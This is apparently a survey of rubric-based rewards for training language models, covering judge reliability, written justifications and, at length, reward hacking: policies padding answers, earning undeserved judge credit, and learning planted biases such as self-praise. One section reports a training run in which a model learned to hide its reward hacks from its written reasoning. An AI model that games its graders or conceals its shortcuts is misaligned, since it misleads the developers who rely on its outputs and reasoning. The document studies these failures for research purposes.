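It is easier to agree that an answer has a fault than to agree where the fault is. This is partly because a verdict has two options, while a solution may have five steps. Annotators may also mark the same fault in different places. If step 2 contains a sign error and step 4 draws an absurd conclusion from it, one annotator may mark step 2, another step 4, and a third both. An omission has no location, so if an answer about the father on a blood thinner doesn't warn against aspirin, there is no sentence to mark.

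Translation researchers faced this problem earlier. Their annotators highlight the words that contain an error and label its type and severity. People who agree that a sentence is mistranslated often highlight different words. The same would happen with the advice "Phone his doctor first thing tomorrow", where one annotator might highlight "first thing tomorrow" and another the whole sentence. Their agreement is 0% if only identical highlights count, 100% if any overlap counts, and 50% (3/6) if we divide the number of words both highlighted by the number that at least one of them did. An agreement figure therefore means little unless the matching rule is reported with it.

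Fixed steps avoid this problem because annotators don't choose where a marked passage begins and ends. People and an automated judge can still disagree about which step to name, as Xie and colleagues found when they tested their judge. When it assessed ten solutions ten times each, its repeated verdicts agreed 98.3% of the time and its choices of step 99.7% of the time. Two of the researchers also annotated 664 rubric items. Their annotations agreed with 89.3% of the judge's verdicts (a kappa of 0.76), but when both they and the judge named a step, it was the same step only 80.7% of the time.

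The judge is thus extremely consistent about where it puts an item, but people would put it elsewhere in about a fifth of cases. If verdict errors and location errors are independent, the judge matches the human annotation on both about 72% of the time.

### Do written justifications improve the scores?

Having to explain its verdict should make a judge examine the answer more closely. The judges that Pan and colleagues tested and the critic *Prometheus* scored answers better when they wrote out their reasons.

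In *When Rubrics Change*, Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to score students' essays from 0 to 4 on skills such as using counterarguments, then tested it on new essays and on skills it had not been trained to score. In some versions, the model wrote a one- or two-sentence justification before the score. In some, it also received a description of what earns each score. Alpha here measures agreement between the model's scores and the human scores.

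| Description of the levels | Justification | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 22.6% | 0.158 | 0.019 |
| No | Yes | 28.4% | 0.220 | 0.007 |
| Yes | No | 36.2% | 0.279 | 0.318 |
| Yes | Yes | 39.9% | 0.353 | 0.346 |

With descriptions of the score levels, justifications raised alpha from 0.318 to 0.346. The gain is small for a test on 100 essays, although accuracy and macro F1 rose too. Without the descriptions, alpha stayed near zero with or without justifications. The descriptions mattered far more than the justifications, so a developer with time for only one improvement would do better to describe the score levels.

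The training justifications may have limited the gain. GPT-4.1 wrote them after seeing the human score, with instructions to defend that score and never question it. The Llama model therefore learned from arguments for a score that was already decided, rather than from examples of weighing the evidence to reach one.

More explanation can make scores worse. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues had the model first rate six general features of an essay, such as how clearly it states its main point. This raised macro F1 from 0.353 to 0.403. When the model also had to write an observation about each feature, macro F1 fell to 0.329 and alpha to 0.195. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the longer texts vary too much for the model to learn a consistent signal.

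A justification is easier to check if it has to quote the answer, as the descriptions in *CDRRM* do. A program can then confirm that the quoted words appear in the answer and reject the verdict if they don't. This catches invented passages but not misread ones. One of Kumar and colleagues' models praised an essay for citing several sources and named the Mona Lisa as one of them. The essay cited no sources, but it did mention the painting, so a quotation would have passed the check. Quotations also can't support a verdict that something is missing. At most, a judge could quote the passage where the missing point belongs.

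### When training changes only the text

When scores for written reasoning are used as a reward, the policy can increase its reward by reasoning better or by writing its reasoning differently. For example, Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (reward hacking) to the model's written reasoning in one training run. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes this as a small run that did not contribute to any production model.

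During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, unmentioned hacks increased about fourfold, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

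In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning them, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused the additional hacking. Google cites the example as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Step rewards could have the same effect. A *PITFALL* item deducts reward for a visible mistake, so a policy can avoid the penalty by leaving out the faulty calculation and stating only its result. *SUGGEST* items create the opposite incentive by rewarding shown work, but the policy may learn to write the expected steps after finding the answer another way.

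How much this matters depends on what the text is for. If the task is to write a proof, a policy that writes a valid one has succeeded, however it found the idea. But developers read private reasoning to learn what the model is doing, and rewarding reasoning that looks good makes it less useful for that.

In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) try to reward reasoning for its effect on the answer as well as for its rubric score. Their policy writes only the reasoning, and a second model, which isn't trained further, uses it to produce the answer. Half of the reward is for a correct answer. The other half is the reasoning's rubric score multiplied by how much the reasoning raises the second model's success rate. If that rate rises from 40% to 70%, reasoning with a score of 0.9 earns 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 before halving, while reasoning with the same score that doesn't change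 the rate earns nothing from this half.

For three small models, this raised average accuracy by 2.0 to 2.6 points on code and 0.8 to 4.5 points on mathematics, compared with rewarding correct answers alone. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rubric score from the effect of measuring how much the reasoning helps the second model. If the reasoning lowers the second model's success rate, the product of the two is negative, so the formula penalizes well-written reasoning more than badly written reasoning.

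The method removes the incentive to write fluent but empty text. It doesn't ensure honesty, because it also rewards text that gives the second model a shortcut for passing the tests.

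## How do models exploit rubric rewards, and what reduces it?

A policy can raise its rubric score without answering better by exploiting the judge's errors or gaps in the rubric. An answer about the father on a blood thinner might say only that "his medication matters here", and a careless judge might accept this as an explanation of the risk of bleeding in the brain. Another answer might meet all three criteria but put the advice to go to hospital after four pages on diet, sleep and fall prevention. A better judge would fix the first problem but not the second, where the verdicts are already correct and the rubric has no criterion against the extra pages.

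### Credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measure the two failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, with either gpt-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. A panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same answers with the same rubrics, but its verdicts did not count toward the reward. Before training, gpt-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both domains.

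Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to pass. The table shows the weighted share of these that all three panel models rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no trend | 19% to 28%, no trend |

Noise could explain part of the rise, because once a policy stops improving, few of its new passes reflect real progress and a larger share must come from a judge grading similar answers differently. But noise doesn't explain why gpt-4o-mini's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. The policy trained with gpt-4o-mini also fell from 29.3% on HealthBench at step 200 to 27.7% at step 450, losing about a fifth of its earlier gain. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b ended at 31.6%.

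The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 verdicts that wrongly gave credit by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer only implied or that lacked a required explanation. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but made a different claim. gpt-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the other judge, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Splitting compound criteria into separate items would probably prevent many of the first kind of mistake.

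### Criteria met, answer worse

To study the second failure, the researchers took the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b and had the panel compare its answers with those of the untrained model. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

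| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. This also affects the correctness rating, because the panel had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. An answer that doubles in length with the same share of errors therefore loses points. That seems to be roughly what happened, since answers that met more of the criteria asking for content tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01). The longer answers are arguably still worse, because a reader meets more errors.

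Human experts had checked the panel models' verdicts on single criteria, where the models reached a macro F1 of about 0.80, but not the models' overall preferences. The evidence for the claim that the answers got worse therefore comes only from language models.

A stronger judge reduced even this failure. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with gpt-4o-mini as the judge, but by only 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

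### Why criteria that ask for content are easy to exploit

If every criterion asks for something to be present and the judge reads correctly, adding a sentence can never lower the reward, so the safest policy is to mention everything. An added sentence can lower the reward if some criteria check for errors, but whoever writes those criteria has to foresee each error, and the judge has to search the whole answer and know what is true. A short answer also meets many of these criteria from the start, so the model can gain little reward by learning to meet them.

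Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify the criteria for 500 medical prompts. Criteria that ask for content, including disclaimers and style, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or forbidden content only 8.6%. The gains from training went mostly to whatever was cheapest to add:

| Type of criterion | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 25.6% | 60.4% |
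| Mentions a topic | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Makes a specific statement | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Contains no false statements | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something forbidden | 59.4% | 53.0% |

These rubrics come from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes one of them, for a question about the typical age of children with nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. A good answer needs one or two sentences. The rubric's 16 criteria include brevity, but also a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two technical synonyms that each appear at least twice.

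Rubric rewards are easier to exploit in some domains than in others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured the incentives to exploit them before any training by editing the untrained model's answers. In medicine, naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points out of 100, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower it. In science, where criteria often require a derivation, naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. After training, the appropriateness of the answers had fallen by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but risen by 16.0 in writing.

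### What happens when researchers plant a bias

In ordinary training, a judge's biases act together and nobody knows the true quality of the answers, so it is hard to say when exploitation begins. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a bias themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric as usual, and the other looks for a single feature, such as self-praise. The reward is

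$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where *b* is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 otherwise. Exploitation begins when the gap between the two scores passes a threshold and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers. The researchers tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent result.

They trained Qwen3-4B with four biases on each of two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct (a set of instructions with constraints). The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. The last column gives the policy's score on a related benchmark, with the score after training without a bonus in brackets.

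| Rewarded feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 (47.4) |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 (47.4) |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| A fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 (33.3) |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 (47.4) |
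| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 (33.3) |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was among successful and unsuccessful answers in the first 60 steps. A value of 1 means it was equally common in both. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, so the ordinary part of the reward probably discouraged it at first, and the policy took longer to learn to exploit it for reward. The order isn't perfect, and six runs are too few to establish a rule.

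Once exploitation began, the feature's frequency usually rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it is hard to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95%.

Self-praise was the last bias to appear and did the most damage on both datasets, leaving the policy worse than before training. A developer who stopped checking after 300 steps would have missed it. Naturally occurring biases may take even longer to appear, because the experiment's bonus of 0.5 is large. An answer counts as successful if the "clean" judge scores it above 0.5, but that judge has its own biases, which the experiment can't separate from quality.

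### Stronger judges

Replacing gpt-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b as the judge is the best-supported way to reduce undeserved credit, but a test on ordinary answers would not have shown how much the change matters. Against experts' labels on answers by older GPT-4 models, gpt-4o-mini had a macro F1 of 0.763 in medicine and 0.745 in science, only four to six points below gpt-oss-120b. Those answers came from models that had never trained against either judge. Training pushes a policy toward answers that its judge wrongly credits, so a small difference in accuracy can lead to a large difference in exploitation.

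A developer can also tell the judge what to watch for. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes policies that earn credit by claiming their answers are correct. After 600 steps of one run, all eight answers to a prompt got full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric gave GRPO no learning signal for those groups. *OPD Before RL* rescored suspicious answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion. *DeepSeekMath-V2* kept retraining its critic on new proofs as the policy improved.

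### Checking from outside, and when to stop

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang et al.) trained Qwen3-8B with gpt-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, gpt-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the policy on a benchmark with different rubrics. Claude costs about 20 times as much, which is too expensive for scoring every training answer but affordable for occasional checks. In medicine, the policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from gpt-4o-mini rose to 72%. In science, its score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

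A judge that marks down long answers could produce this pattern if the answers keep getting longer. In science, every answer from late in training reached the length limit, which may account for much of the fall. A judge that is always too strict by the same amount can't produce the pattern, because it would lower the whole curve equally.

One remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut raises the score every time. All the answers in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. Between steps 400 and 600, leaving out half the criteria raised Claude's average score from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Leaving out 60% did slightly worse than leaving out none, as did the opposite approach of giving more weight to criteria on which the answers differ. Almost every setting was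 run only once.

For a developer, the peak scores matter more than the late scores, which Yang and colleagues treat as the main result. The science policy trained on full rubrics peaked at 67.5%, about 10 points above the late average of the policy trained with criteria randomly omitted. Omitting criteria raised the peak only slightly, to 69.8%. Stopping training at the right time therefore helps more than omitting criteria, but it requires an outside score, and choosing the best of many checkpoints on the same test slightly inflates the result.

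Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find that moment without an outside judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, sample answers, and compare the probability the policy assigns to these answers with and without the rubric in the prompt. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers unaided, and stops shrinking when learning stalls. In four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, and the two had a correlation of at least 0.91. But the measure compares the policy with answers written to satisfy the rubric, so if the rubric rewards padding, the measure can keep improving while the answers get worse.

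### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes about the highest-scoring answers do most of the harm. They consider reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let *u* be an answer's reward and *q*(*u*) its true quality, both expressed as the share of the starting model's answers that it beats. After training, the average quality is

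$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. The exponential gives the top of the scale most of the weight. With β = 0.1, a perfect reward produces an average quality of 0.90. Reversing the order of the worst half of the answers lowers this by only 0.002, while reversing the order of the best half lowers it to 0.60.

To improve rubrics at the top, GPT-4.1 compares two strong answers and adds criteria that separate them. For example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied until it added a criterion requiring urgent imaging. In the full method, the current rubric scores 16 answers from several strong models, GPT-4.1 refines the rubric using the best two, and the process repeats. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with each rubric, and GPT-4.1 compared its medical answers with those of Qwen3-8B:

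| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| The same, with answers from several models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

In longer runs, the performance of policies trained on the first rubrics soon peaked and then declined, while training on the last rubric delayed the decline. But even the last rubric matched GPT-4.1's preference between two strong answers only 47.9% of the time, compared with 40.3% for the first rubric, counting ties as errors.

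The formula justifies focusing on the answers with the highest rewards, but those answers may not be good. Giving full marks to a padded answer does as much damage as confusing an excellent answer with a good one, and comparing two excellent answers won't reveal that mistake. The new criteria may even encourage padding if they mostly require more content, as the one about imaging does.

### Grouping criteria, or adding one

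*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the loss of appropriateness to the weighted sum, and proposes ProRubric, which replaces that sum within each group of criteria. The researchers also tested simpler explanations. The policy trained on the weighted sum wrote answers about four times as long as before, but a version that was 42% shorter scored hardly better (27.1 against 26.0). A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but mainly by preventing the policy from learning much.

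Mahmoud and colleagues instead blame missing penalties, and one of the ProRubric experiments supports that explanation too. It added the same criterion to every rubric, that the answer should address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. With the weighted sum, this raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, to 34.2. Grouping alone raised it by 10.8 points and both changes together by 17.1, so the two explanations seem to describe largely separate problems. But the extra criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' test criteria, which makes its gain easier to achieve. Even with both changes, the policy scored 43.1 on appropriateness, compared with 54.1 before training.

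Other methods add more specific penalties. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a language model to look for flaws that high-scoring answers share, such as padding or formulaic openings, and turn them into negative criteria. It targets reward models trained on preferences, but the same search could supply penalties for a rubric, much as *DR Tulu* adds negative criteria during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead fixes defects in the rubric before training starts.

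### Does every remedy just add another proxy?

A sceptic could object that all these remedies replace one imperfect measure with another, which the policy will eventually exploit too. This is a fair objection to anything that becomes part of the reward, including a stronger judge or a new criterion. It is weaker against a judge used only for testing, because training never rewards the policy for that judge's mistakes. The test judge can still share weaknesses with the training judge, so it matters how different the two are:

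| Remedy | Training judge | Who checked the result | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | gpt-oss-120b | Three models from different companies | Less undeserved credit, but still worse answers than before training |
| Random omission of criteria | gpt-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Late scores 2 to 7 points higher, but still falling |
| Rubrics refined on excellent answers | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1, which also wrote the rubrics | Higher win rates and a later decline |
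| Grouped criteria (ProRubric) | Doubao-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna | Appropriateness 10.8 and 5.9 points higher, but below the untrained model |
| Dropping criteria with noisy verdicts (*RAR²*) | gpt-oss-120b | Human experts, without knowing which model wrote what | Preferred in 72 of 100 medical pairs, against 9 |

*Chasing the Tail* has the least independent comparison. Zhang and colleagues chose this design so that differences in taste between the rubric's author and the final judge would not obscure the rubric's effect. Their scores on HealthBench and PRBench are better evidence, because experts wrote the criteria for both. But about three quarters of HealthBench's weight also goes to criteria that reward including content, so a higher score there doesn't rule out padding.

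ProRubric shows that even independent judges may disagree about whether training improved a model's answers. When two judges compared whole medical answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the one trained with ProRubric in 33% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 80%. GPT-5.6-luna also rated ProRubric's answers slightly less appropriate than those from simply grouping the original criteria (20.3 against 22.4). DeepSeek-V4-Pro had written the grouped criteria that it later helped to test, although groups written by another model gave a similar result. Its verdicts agree with physicians' almost as well as physicians agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on HealthBench's measure), but the gap is wider on complex answers (0.45 against 0.57).

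Which of these models is better for a patient depends on which judge is right, and no physician compared the answers. The blind test in *RAR²* used only 100 pairs per domain, so a similar test of ProRubric would be small compared with the training runs.
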